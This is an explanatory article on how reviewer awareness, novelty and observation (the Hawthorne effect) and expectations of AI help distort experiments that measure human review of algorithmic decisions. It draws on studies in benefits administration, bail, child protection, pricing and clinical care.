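# How reviewer awareness, novelty and observation distort experiments on human review of algorithmic decisions

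## What a human-review experiment measures and what its participants know

Many organisations use algorithms to make or suggest decisions about people, and employ staff to check the results. Welfare agencies do this with benefit claims, courts with bail and immigration departments with work permits. The checks matter because the algorithms make mistakes, occasionally on a large scale. According to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a model that Michigan's labour department began using in 2013 to spot fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

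A human-review experiment tries to measure how much human review achieves. It compares decisions that had human review with decisions that did not, or reviewers who had algorithmic help with reviewers who did not. Participants usually know that researchers are studying them, and many are new to the system on trial. The organisation mostly wants to know how reviewers will work after several years, but the experiment covers only a few weeks, during which they may work differently.

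### Two kinds of experiment

Experiment A compares reviewers who have algorithmic help with reviewers who don't. Magesh and colleagues ran one with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, whose adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment insurance. Adjudicators often have to send follow-up questions to the claimant or the former employer, and the researchers built a language-model tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight adjudicators each worked through ten old claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Adjudicators differ so much that comparing separate groups would have required far more of them. Each of the 200 claims went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted midway and didn't finish.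 Quality-assurance staff then compared drafts in pairs and chose the one they would rather send. They showed no clear preference for drafts written with or without the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds a claim, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In a larger experiment in child protection, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) randomised whether the social workers who choose which families to investigate could consult a risk score for each of 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among the children whose cases came with a score.

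Experiment B compares human-reviewed decisions with automated-only decisions. The clearest example comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets discounts and category managers can override it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, randomised products across eight countries for 13 days. In one group the company applied the managers' overrides as usual, and in the other it blocked them and kept the algorithm's price. Managers had overridden about 7 percent of the prices. On those products, blocking the overrides cut revenue by 38 percent and had no statistically significant effect on profit. However, blocking the half of the overrides that a forecast expected to do better reduced profit. In an earlier 15-day pilot, the company blocked only overrides that the forecast ranked in the bottom half, and profit rose. The design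 of the experiment and the finding that some overrides help while others do harm carry over to public administration, but the percentages probably don't, because a discount has no right answer in the way that a benefit claim does.

Experiment B is hard to run where the stakes are high, because some people must receive decisions that no human has checked. Grimon and Mills call an algorithm-only arm "legally and practically infeasible" in child protection. Most other examples come from settings where that objection is weaker. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI system alone with advice that a human and the system produced together. In *Putting a human in the loop*, an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, 292 people either delegated a prediction completely to an algorithm or could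 adjust its recommendation. Being able to adjust the recommendation made people more willing to use the algorithm and made the predictions less accurate.

Experiment A tests whether an algorithm helps a reviewer, while experiment B tests whether a reviewer improves on an algorithm. An agency that has already automated its decisions and is considering whether to keep its reviewers needs the result of B. Researchers can partly avoid the need to run B by recording what the algorithm would have recommended in every case, including those where the reviewer never sees the recommendation. They can then compare the reviewer with the algorithm without letting the algorithm decide.

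Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this with a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A judge saw a risk assessment for a random subset of arrestees, and the researchers had the assessment's recommendation for all of them. They could therefore compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment and the assessment alone, although the trial had no arm for the last. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done if released without it (statisticians call this the selective labels problem), so the method can only give upper and lower bounds on how the assessment alone would have compared. The bounds were still tight enough to show that the assessment alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

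### Catch rate, wrong-override rate and net errors prevented

A reviewer can improve an algorithm's decisions only by correcting wrong ones, and can do harm by changing right ones. The catch rate, c, is the share of the algorithm's wrong decisions that reviewers correct. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of its correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones.

Suppose reviewers check N decisions and the algorithm's error rate is e. Then N·e decisions are wrong, and reviewers fix N·e·c of them. The other N(1 − e) are right, and reviewers spoil N(1 − e)·w of those. The difference is the number of errors that review prevents:

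Net errors prevented = N[e·c − (1 − e)·w]

Experiment B estimates this quantity by counting the errors in each arm and subtracting one total from the other. To get c and w separately, researchers need the algorithm's original output for each case, the reviewer's final decision, and a judgement about which was right. The person who makes that judgement is called the outcome assessor.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated benefit decisions a year and 4 percent are wrong. Its reviewers then have 400 errors to catch and 9,600 correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn. The 4 percent is an assumption, and real systems can do much worse. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of food stamp denials in the United States are incorrect. The table applies the formula to four made-up pairs of rates.

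| Catch rate (c) | Wrong-override rate (w) | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 48 | 152 |
| 50% | 1% | 200 | 96 | 104 |
| 50% | 2% | 200 | 192 | 8 |
| 60% | 2% | 240 | 192 | 48 |

With 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, review reduces the total number of errors only if the catch rate is more than 24 times the wrong-override rate. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly overrides one correct decision in fifty barely reduces the total. A trial that reports only a catch rate therefore leaves out the wrong-override rate, which may determine whether review helped. The formula also counts all errors equally, which an agency may not accept, since wrongly stopping someone's income is usually worse than a small overpayment.

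The two rates have older equivalents in signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. If the signal is a wrong algorithmic decision, the catch rate corresponds to what *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines as the hit rate, and the wrong-override rate to the false-alarm rate. The theory separates how well a person can tell signal from noise (sensitivity) from how readily the person reports a signal (bias). A reviewer who grows more suspicious without getting better at telling good decisions from bad ones will catch more errors but also override more correct decisions. In the table, a reviewer who moves from the second row to the fourth has a better catch rate but prevents fewer than half as many errors.

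Estimating c is also harder than estimating w, because errors are rare. If the agency in the example tested its reviewers on 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, about 40 would be wrong. If the reviewers caught 20 of those, their measured catch rate would be 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Agencies already sample decisions in ways that could supply some of these numbers. In Canada's employment-insurance system, agents manually check randomly selected claims where officials expect no change in benefits, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. These checks can give an estimate of e if the agents judge the claims correctly.

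### Who knows what

Blinding means keeping someone in a trial from learning which arm a person or a case belongs to. In an open-label trial, participants know which arm they or their cases are in. These terms come from medicine, where the participants are usually patients. In human-review experiments, the reviewer, the person the decision affects and the outcome assessor are three different people, so it matters which of them is blinded. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the bail trial as single-blinded, by which they mean that the arrestee did not know whether the judge had seen the risk assessment. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the trial had only one judge, who received the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The trial was therefore open-label for the judge, whose decisions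 it measured.

There are three separate things that people in these experiments may know.

One thing participants may know is that a study is under way. Researchers can seldom hide this when they have to recruit reviewers, train them and have them use a prototype, as in Colorado. They can hide it when the experiment takes place after the reviewer has finished. In Zalando's pilot, the category managers proposed prices as usual, unaware of the experiment, and the blocking happened afterwards. Type B experiments suit this because they can change what happens to a reviewer's decision without changing the reviewer's work.

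Participants can know they are in a study without knowing what it compares. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation in which participants each reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. After training, the researchers put participants with an AI assistant and those without one in separate rooms, and kept each group from learning about the other condition. Everyone knew they were in an exercise, but the people without the assistant had no obvious reason to think they were a control group.

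Participants may also know whether an algorithm is involved in a particular case. In experiment A, the help is normally a score or draft on the screen, so a reviewer who gets it will almost certainly notice. A reviewer checking an automated decision also has to see that decision, though researchers can sometimes disguise where it came from. The algorithm is easier to hide when it only chooses which cases a person looks at.

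The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests for Universal Credit advances (early payments to new benefit claimants) that have a high risk of fraud. It refers these requests to staff, mixed with requests from a random control group. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, states that staff see no risk rating and are not told that the model generated the referral. According to the department's figures for 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample. That ratio is more believable because the staff who decided the cases were not told which requests the model had flagged.

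The *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), warns that officers may assess an application less strictly if they know that the model has already found the applicant eligible, which is why such a label would matter. The document does not measure this risk.

Last, the outcome assessor might know what the reviewer decided. An assessor who has seen the decision may drift towards agreeing with it, or may judge it more harshly after learning that a machine had a part in it. Researchers can usually prevent this by having the assessor work out the right answer from the case file alone, though this takes staff time. Where the assessor has to look at the reviewer's work itself, researchers can remove the signs of who or what produced it. The Colorado raters saw the drafts but did not know whether an adjudicator,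 the tool or both had written them. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem by taking their main outcome from hospital records, so nobody had to judge the social workers' choices.

### Observation, novelty and the steady state

The observation effect, often called the Hawthorne effect, is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being watched or studied. For example, a reviewer might read every file twice because a researcher will see the results.

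The novelty effect is a change in behaviour caused by a system or task being new, and it fades with use. An unfamiliar tool may make reviewers more careful or clumsier. Blinding does not remove the effect, because reviewers who don't know that a trial is running are still new to the system.

Habituation is a decline in response to something met repeatedly. Here, it means that reviewers inspect the algorithm's outputs less as they see more of them. The steady state is the level at which reviewers' behaviour settles after the effects of observation and novelty have worn off. An agency that wants to know what review will be worth over the years should use the steady-state values of c and w in the formula. If the catch rate falls after the trial, the trial's figure for net errors prevented will be too high.

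Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give part of this an exact form for experiments of type A. They consider a reviewer's decision at some point t in a sequence. The immediate effect is the difference in outcome between getting algorithmic help for the very first time at t and never having had it. The habituation effect is the difference between having had help on every decision up to and including t and getting it for the first time at t. It can be positive or negative, so their use of the word is broader than a falling response. Add the two and the result is the global effect, which compares constant help with no help at all:

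Global effect at t = immediate effect at t + habituation effect at t

The habituation effect is by definition zero at a reviewer's first decision, so the experiment measures only a newcomer's reaction. The effect can grow as reviewers keep using the algorithm, but a short trial captures little of it. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt in any way with behaviour that changes over repeated use.

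## Extra care by reviewers who know they are observed

The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, the factory's owner, Western Electric, and the National Research Council tested whether better lighting made workers there more productive. The workers were women in three departments who mostly assembled switches and wound coils. The experimenters varied the artificial light between 4 and 36 foot-candles. In the last phase, they blacked out the windows of one room and lowered the light until it reached 1.4 foot-candles for a single day. Textbooks later said that output rose after every change, even when the light was reduced, because the workers were responding to the attention. Further experiments on rest breaks and working hours followed until 1932, and a textbook introduced the phrase "Hawthorne effect" in 1953.

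For decades nobody analysed the lighting data statistically, and experts thought the records had been destroyed. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and their paper *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009, journal version 2011) describes the familiar accounts of the data as "entirely fictional". Output jumped on the first day of new lighting, but that day was always a Monday, because the experimenters made their changes on Sundays. Output jumped just as much on Mondays when nothing had changed, because the workers produced very little on Saturdays. Output was also 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were running than before they started, but that difference disappeared when Levitt and List compared days within the same room, month and year. The workers responded slightly more to artificial light, which they knew the experimenters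 controlled, than to daylight, but Levitt and List call this evidence weak.

The factory is therefore poor evidence for the effect, and later studies provide better evidence. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies that had set out to measure the effect, 18 of them in health. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to tell.

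McCambridge and colleagues combined the studies with yes-or-no outcomes using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio here compares the odds for people who took part in research with the odds for people who didn't. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Across eight studies whose participants knew they were being watched or studied, the ratio was 1.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.41. With an effect of that size, a reviewer who normally catches half of an algorithm's errors would catch about 55 percent. Five randomised trials gave a ratio of only 1.06, with an interval that includes 1, but all five tested the effect of answering a questionnaire or an interviewer's questions, which is very different from watching a professional at work. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no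 single Hawthorne effect" and that little is certain about when it occurs or how large it is.

Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, combined 15 later studies and got an odds ratio of 1.41. It was 1.04 (interval 0.99 to 1.09) in the eight studies they rated as better evidence and 1.79 in the seven weaker ones. In weak designs, such as comparing the same people before and after a study begins, other changes can look like an effect of being watched, so the 1.79 deserves less trust. Many of the participants were patients or healthy volunteers, though, and their position differs from that of a reviewer checking someone else's decision.

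### Professionals with and without an observer

*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) best shows how the effect of observation fades. To learn how clinicians worked before the research team arrived, the researchers interviewed patients leaving consultations at outpatient clinics in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They scored patients' reports of what the clinician had asked and examined against a checklist. A doctor from the team then sat in on consultations while the interviews continued. Patient-reported quality was steady before the team came, rose by 13 percentage points when it arrived, and then fell steadily, returning to roughly its old level between the 10th and 15th consultations. Because quality had been steady beforehand, tiredness over the day is unlikely to explain the fall.

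The team sat in with only 12 clinicians in this part of the work, and it had an average of 6 patient interviews per clinician from before its arrival and 11 from after. The estimate of when the effect ended therefore depends heavily on the clinicians with the most patients. Patients' reports are also imperfect. According to a World Bank blog post co-written by Brinda Gokul, patients and observers who reported on the same consultation agreed on about 70 percent of the items.

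If reviewers of automated decisions behaved like these clinicians, extra care would barely affect a trial with hundreds of cases per reviewer, but a short exercise would mostly measure that extra care. Participants in the default-judgment simulation described earlier had only 12 cases each, so they would have taken extra care throughout. But "ten to fifteen cases" is not a general rule, because other studies found different patterns.

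*Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews* (Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues, 2016) also used records from Tanzania, covering 19,579 consultations at 18 clinics. On two randomly chosen days a week, an interviewer stood outside the clinic and questioned patients as they left, and staff knew when the interviewer was there. On those days, clinicians had 11 percent higher odds of recording a malaria test result, 17 percent lower odds of prescribing a malaria drug to a patient who had tested negative, and 27 percent lower odds of prescribing one without any recorded test. All three differences point towards better practice, but none was statistically significant, and they didn't shrink steadily over the year. The change over time was significant only for test recording, which was better on interview days at the start and end of the trial and worse in the middle, for reasons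 the researchers could not identify.

Two features of the design probably made the effect look small. The interviewers were local people without medical training, who may have been less intimidating than a doctor in the consulting room would have been. The clinicians also always knew that they were in a trial and that researchers would photograph their records, so they were still being observed to some extent on days without interviews.

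*The influence of observation and setting on community health workers' practices* (Rowe, Olewe and colleagues, 2006) compared how the same 103 volunteer health workers in Kenya treated sick children in two settings. In their villages, nobody watched them and they kept their own registers. Later, they treated children in a hospital as part of an evaluation. The researchers counted an error whenever a worker failed to prescribe a treatment that followed from the worker's own written findings, a task close to that of a benefits reviewer applying a rule to facts already on file. The error rate was 16.4 percentage points lower in the hospital (confidence interval 7.1 to 25.6). Errors were less frequent even on the inpatient wards, where evaluators were present but did not watch each consultation. However, the hospital also differed from the villages in other ways, possibly including better light,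 different drug supplies and easier conversations with parents, and Rowe and colleagues could not separate these from the effect of observation.

Hand hygiene allows a clearer comparison because machines can record it whether or not a person is watching. The post by Gokul and a colleague reports figures from a Canadian hospital that electronically tracked both its hand-gel dispensers and its hygiene auditors. Staff used a dispenser 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see it, 1.48 times when no auditor could, and 1.07 times in the week before the auditors came.

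Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring*, fitted Wi-Fi dispensers in a German intensive care unit and sent a trained student to observe on ten mornings. The student saw staff clean their hands on 70 percent of the occasions when guidelines required it. Staff used the dispensers an average of 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student there, and 2.6 times in the same rooms on mornings without the student. The researchers estimated from the dispenser data that the ordinary rate was about 53 percent, but scaling 70 percent by the drop in average use gives about 47 percent. Use fell back to its old level as soon as the student left. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded between 80 and 85 percent in the same unit over the years, so the observer's seniority seems to matter as well.

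*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that staff in an intensive care unit in São Paulo cleaned their hands on 40 percent of occasions when no observer was present, and on between 51 and 71 percent when one was. The 40 percent figure covers all hours of the day and night, so some of the difference may come from when the observers visited.

I expect observation to have one of its larger effects on hand hygiene. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review by an expert task force, names three conditions that make the effect larger: many opportunities to comply while the observer is there, low initial compliance and an easy action. Using a dispenser takes a second or two, and hospital staff know when to do it. Finding a mistake in an automated benefit decision may take twenty minutes with the file, and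 a reviewer who tries harder can still miss it.

Several of the studies that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed support this distinction. The table gives the results for five groups of professionals.

| Who | What researchers measured | Unobserved or unaware | Observed or aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians (10) | Antibiotics prescribed for viral infections, where they don't help | 46% | 17% |
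| Intensive care staff | Use of hand rub when required | 29% | 45% |
| Family doctors (91) | Antibiotics prescribed for a skin infection | 42% | 42% |
| Obstetricians | Estimates of a baby's weight that fell within 10% of the birth weight | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Academic peer reviewers (465) | Quality of the review, as rated by the paper's author | No difference | No difference |

The paediatricians changed a habit they could drop at will. They knew that researchers were recording their consultations for a study of communication, but not that the researchers were interested in prescribing. The obstetricians could not estimate weights more accurately by trying harder, except perhaps for the heaviest babies. The comparison of family doctors is less informative, because only 14 of the 91 took part in the case reviews that served as observation.

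Of these groups, the peer reviewers are most like people who review algorithmic decisions at a desk. A medical journal randomly chose which of them would know they were in a study, and the 149 who knew wrote reviews no better than the 316 who didn't. But even the unaware reviewers expected an editor to read their reports critically, while a caseworker who approves an automated decision may have no such reader.

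### Gains that last

Being observed can also lead to lasting improvement, in which case a trial's results would partly hold up after it ends. Leonard and Masatu (2017), in *Changing health care provider performance through measurement*, repeatedly measured over ten weeks how closely 96 Tanzanian clinicians followed treatment protocols. The clinicians improved, and 18 months after the project ended, the 45 whom the researchers measured again were still 5 percentage points better than at the start. The clinicians had received no new training, equipment or money, but they had received information and encouragement, so the gain can't be credited to observation alone. The 51 clinicians whom the researchers didn't measure again may have kept up less of the improvement.

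Hospital inspections similarly combine observation with lasting change. According to *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, 15 studies found that accreditation had a positive effect on patients' outcomes and 5 found no effect. Accredited hospitals have to meet written standards all year, so we can't tell from these results how staff behave while inspectors are present. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) came closer by comparing weeks within the same American hospitals. Patients admitted during an unannounced inspection were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the weeks before and after it. This is consistent with staff temporarily working more carefully, though death rates don't show what they did differently.

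### Why observation changes behaviour

One explanation is accountability, meaning that people work more carefully when they expect to have to justify what they did. Direct evidence on this comes from people who supervise automated systems.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, shows the basic problem. Eighty students did a simulated flying task that required responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention, and the experimenter warned them that it sometimes made mistakes while the gauges never did. The aid failed to report six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for the students who worked without it. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, so their catch rate for wrong recommendations was about 35 percent, even though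 the correct answer was on the screen.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability reduces such errors by telling some participants in a similar task that they would have to answer for their performance. Those held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Researchers who tell participants in a human-review experiment that someone will compare their decisions with the right answers create similar accountability, whether or not they intend to.

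Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots flying simulated flights with automated cockpits, and it had no significant effect on their performance. In a later analysis, whether the pilots themselves felt accountable did matter. This suggests that observation adds little for people who already hold themselves to account. *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap Between a Doctor's Best* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008) reports a similar pattern among Tanzanian doctors, who on average carried out about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and about 10 percentage points more when the research team first arrived. Some of the organisations that employed them saw almost no rise, and Leonard and Masatu argue that those doctors were already working close to their best. By the same reasoning, an agency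 whose supervisors regularly audit reviewers' decisions should see a smaller observation effect than one that never rechecks them.

A second explanation is that observation reminds people of a standard they already know. This is how Leonard and Masatu interpret the lasting gain in their ten-week project. A reminder can work without an observer. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes an American experiment in which researchers sent a random sample of households five postcards about their participation in a study of electricity use, and the households used 2.7 percent less. McCambridge and colleagues report that after a memo announced a study, paramedics filled in more of their reports on patients' medication and allergies, but not on medical history. In a trial of human review, training sessions, consent forms and weekly emails from the research team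 could act as reminders, and they usually stop when the trial does.

It is hard to tell whether observers change behavior by reminding people or by making them accountable, but the German hospital study fits accountability better. Staff had constant reminders from posters, training and feedback, yet they cleaned their hands more often only while someone was there to count.

People may also shift effort from one part of the job to another. On interview days, the clinicians in the study by Leurent and colleagues recorded about two more consultations each day but more often left out the patient's village and insurance status. The pattern is mixed, since they left out the patient's age less often, and some of it may come from how the researchers photographed the records. The possibility still matters for reviewers with a queue, because a reviewer who spends twice as long on each file during a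 trial can catch more errors while the rest of the work piles up, and will have to speed up again afterwards. A trial that records only decisions will miss this, but researchers can easily check for it by logging the time spent on each case and the size of the queue.

### When the effect cancels between the arms

In *The Hawthorne Effect*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 176 people with dementia to frequent or minimal follow-up visits in a trial of the herbal remedy ginkgo. After six months, those with frequent visits scored two points better on a 70-point test of cognition, a difference about as large as the benefit of some dementia drugs. The ginkgo had no detectable effect. People who run trials often argue that observation is harmless because it affects both arms. McCarney and colleagues make this argument about drug trials, saying the difference between treatment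 and control should survive, although patients in both groups will appear to do better than they would in ordinary care.

For experiment A, the comparison of reviewers with and without algorithmic help, the argument goes as follows. Let Y₀ be the share of decisions that unobserved reviewers get right without help, and Y₁ the share they get right with help. The agency wants to know the difference, Y₁ − Y₀. Now suppose that observation adds h₀ to the share in the arm without help and h₁ to the share in the arm with help. The trial measures:

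(Y₁ + h₁) − (Y₀ + h₀) = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (h₁ − h₀)

If observation changes reviewers' performance equally in both arms (h₁ = h₀), the effects cancel and the trial correctly estimates how much the algorithm helps, but it still misestimates how well reviewers perform in each arm.

The effect of observation may not cancel out when the two arms are compared, even if observation removes the same proportion of errors in each. Suppose reviewers get 80 percent of cases right without help and 84 percent with it, and observation removes a quarter of the errors in both arms. Accuracy rises to 85 and 88 percent, and the measured benefit of help falls from 4 points to 3.

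Larger imbalances could go in either direction. The students in Skitka's experiment missed almost nothing when they worked without the aid, so extra care could hardly have improved their results. With the aid, they missed many events that they could have seen. If observation makes people check a machine more thoroughly, h₁ will be greater than h₀, and the trial will make the algorithm look more useful than it is. But observation might instead push reviewers without the algorithm to do the thorough work that it would otherwise have prompted. The Colorado adjudicators knew that their follow-up questions were part of a study. If they wrote unusually good questions in the weeks without the tool, the trial would have understated what the tool adds in ordinary weeks.

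There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. Leurent and colleagues tested whether the effect of interview days differed between clinics that had received extra training and clinics that hadn't, and found no sign of a difference on any of their three outcomes. This is mildly reassuring, but the overall effect of interview days was small and uncertain, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between arms. Training also differs from an on-screen score, which gives reviewers something to check or rely on.

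In experiment B the effect can't cancel, because the automated-only arm has no reviewer to observe and the algorithm produces the same outputs whoever is watching. Let Δc and Δw be the amounts that observation adds to the catch rate and to the wrong-override rate. The trial then measures:

N[e(c + Δc) − (1 − e)(w + Δw)]

Subtracting the true number of errors prevented leaves the amount by which observation distorts the result:

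N[e·Δc − (1 − e)·Δw]

In the earlier example, the agency's reviewers prevent a net 104 errors a year if they catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly override 1 percent of correct decisions. If observation raises the catch rate to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the trial will measure 144, which overstates the value of review by more than a third. If observation also lowers the rate of wrong overrides to 0.5 percent, the trial will measure 192.

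Observation could also make reviewers more suspicious, since they know the researchers are interested in the errors they catch. If the wrong-override rate rose to 1.5 percent along with the 60 percent catch rate, the trial would show 96 errors prevented, slightly fewer than the true figure. With 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, a rise of only about 0.4 points in the wrong-override rate cancels a 10-point rise in the catch rate. The usual assumption that observation makes reviewers look better is therefore safer for the catch rate than for the net value of review.

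The same problem affects studies that have no automated-only arm but compare a reviewer with the algorithm's recorded recommendations. If taking part in the Dane County bail trial made the judge more careful, for example, it would have widened the judge's lead over the risk assessment. Zalando's pilot avoided this problem because the managers didn't know it was taking place.

### What reviewers can do and what they ordinarily do

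Leonard and Masatu use the gap between doctors' observed and ordinary work to measure effort. A silent observer does not teach a doctor any medicine, so a doctor who does better when observed must have been able to do better all along. Researchers often estimate the gap between ability and practice by testing doctors on invented cases, but a doctor may describe an examination well and carry it out badly. Watching the same doctor with real patients avoids that problem.

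The argument is persuasive for short periods but weaker for a whole working year, since a reviewer who can be very careful for a morning may not be able to keep it up through 200 cases a week. Observation also leads people to do what they believe a good professional should do, which may differ from what is correct. Most of the Tanzanian doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the observer arrived. Doctors at one organisation, which people suspected of ordering unnecessary tests, ordered fewer, and the number gradually rose again. Leonard and Masatu infer that these doctors didn't think their usual practice was right, but nobody had established how many tests the patients needed.

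Extra effort can also be partly for show. A doctor can ask more questions without making a better diagnosis, and a reviewer can open every document in a file without reading it. In Tanzania, consultations that followed the protocol more closely also had more accurate diagnoses, according to the post by Gokul and a colleague, so the added questions probably did some good. It's better to measure reviewers' corrected decisions than their clicks or minutes, which observation can inflate without benefiting the people affected.

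Comparing the observed catch rate with one measured covertly can help an agency work out why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch 60 percent of planted errors when they know about the test and 30 percent when they don't, more training is unlikely to help much, because they already know how to find the errors. The agency would do better to look at their workload and at whether anybody checks their decisions. If they catch 30 percent either way, the likelier causes are missing information, unclear rules or errors that no reviewer could detect from the file. Even without a covert test, an observed catch rate of 30 percent is a concern, since reviewers are unlikely to catch more when nobody is watching.

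## Reactions to knowing which cases have algorithmic help

Reviewers in an open-label trial know which of their cases come with algorithmic help, and that can change how they work even if nobody watches them more closely. They may expect the tool to make them better, or try to produce the result the researchers seem to want. They may also work harder on the cases without help to avoid being outperformed by a machine, and a reviewer who handles both kinds of case may carry habits from one to the other.

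These reactions matter mostly for experiment A, where anything that changes reviewers' accuracy more in one arm than in the other distorts the measured value of help.

### Expecting the tool to work

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested whether an imaginary AI can have a placebo effect. They recruited 369 people online to solve 20 puzzles, each a scrambled English word. They told one group that it would have no assistance, and another that software would make the puzzles easier or harder depending on its mistakes. They told a third group that an AI would read their stress through their webcams and choose puzzles to suit. There was no AI, and everyone got the same puzzles in random order.

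The researchers analysed the results of 255 people, after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions or solved almost no puzzles. People who believed that the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without assistance, and afterwards still thought they had. The webcam story didn't raise expectations significantly. The group without assistance and the group with the mistake-based software each solved 71 percent of the puzzles, and the webcam group solved 68 percent. None of these differences was significant.

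In a follow-up with 75 people after exclusions, everyone attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without, but solved about 24 (61 percent) both times. People who expected the most from the AI did somewhat better with it than without it (a correlation of 0.28). The researchers didn't control how much each person expected from the AI, so this doesn't show that higher expectations caused the gain.

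Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a very small gain. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to say which of two letters, such as E or F, it was. Each did 200 rounds with a supposed AI switched on and 200 with it switched off. They believed the AI used electrodes on their fingers to match the pace to their stress, but the pace was random throughout. Among the 58 people in the analysis, accuracy was 90.1 percent with the AI "on" and 89.4 percent with it "off", and responses were 7 milliseconds faster with it "on". Practice had a larger effect, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

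It isn't clear that belief caused even this gain. After the researchers revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they hadn't believed in the AI and 27 said they had been partly suspicious. The doubters had gained as much as the believers, though some of them may have begun to doubt only after learning of the deception.

Kloft and colleagues had also told half the participants that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. These people still expected to do better with it. The researchers repeated this part online with 90 people, measuring only their expectations. Participants who had to pass a test showing they understood the warning became more cautious and no longer expected to get more letters right, but they still expected to do better overall.

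In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They falsely told the students that an AI would smooth their movements in one round and use readings from a sensor on the hand in another, and they staged a small setup error to make this believable. On a seven-point scale, the students' expectations rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for either AI version. The students missed 9.0 percent of targets with the plain mouse, 8.2 percent with the supposed smoothing and 9.0 percent with the supposed sensor readings, and their speed barely changed. Many still described the smoothing as faster or more intuitive. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Kloft and colleagues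 found.

The same gap between expectations and results appears outside computing. In *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance*, people knowingly took a placebo. They expected to do better on a creativity task and said that their attention had improved, but they did no better on the task.

According to Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Robin Welsch, who worked on both the puzzle and the letter experiments, concluded that many studies in the field "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems". The concern is reasonable for studies that ask people whether a tool helped them, because expectations inflate their answers. It is less convincing for studies that check whether decisions were right, where an imaginary AI raised accuracy by less than one percentage point or not at all.

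Reviewing a benefit claim differs from all of these tasks because a reviewer can choose how long to spend on the file and how far to trust the tool. Expectations could therefore matter more, and not always in the tool's favour. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 people played a card game where each card could win or lose them points. In one round they believed that a device on their head was sharpening their thinking with inaudible sounds. The more they expected from the device, the more risks they took. A reviewer who expects a lot from the tool might similarly check less and miss more of its mistakes, which would lower the measured value of the help.

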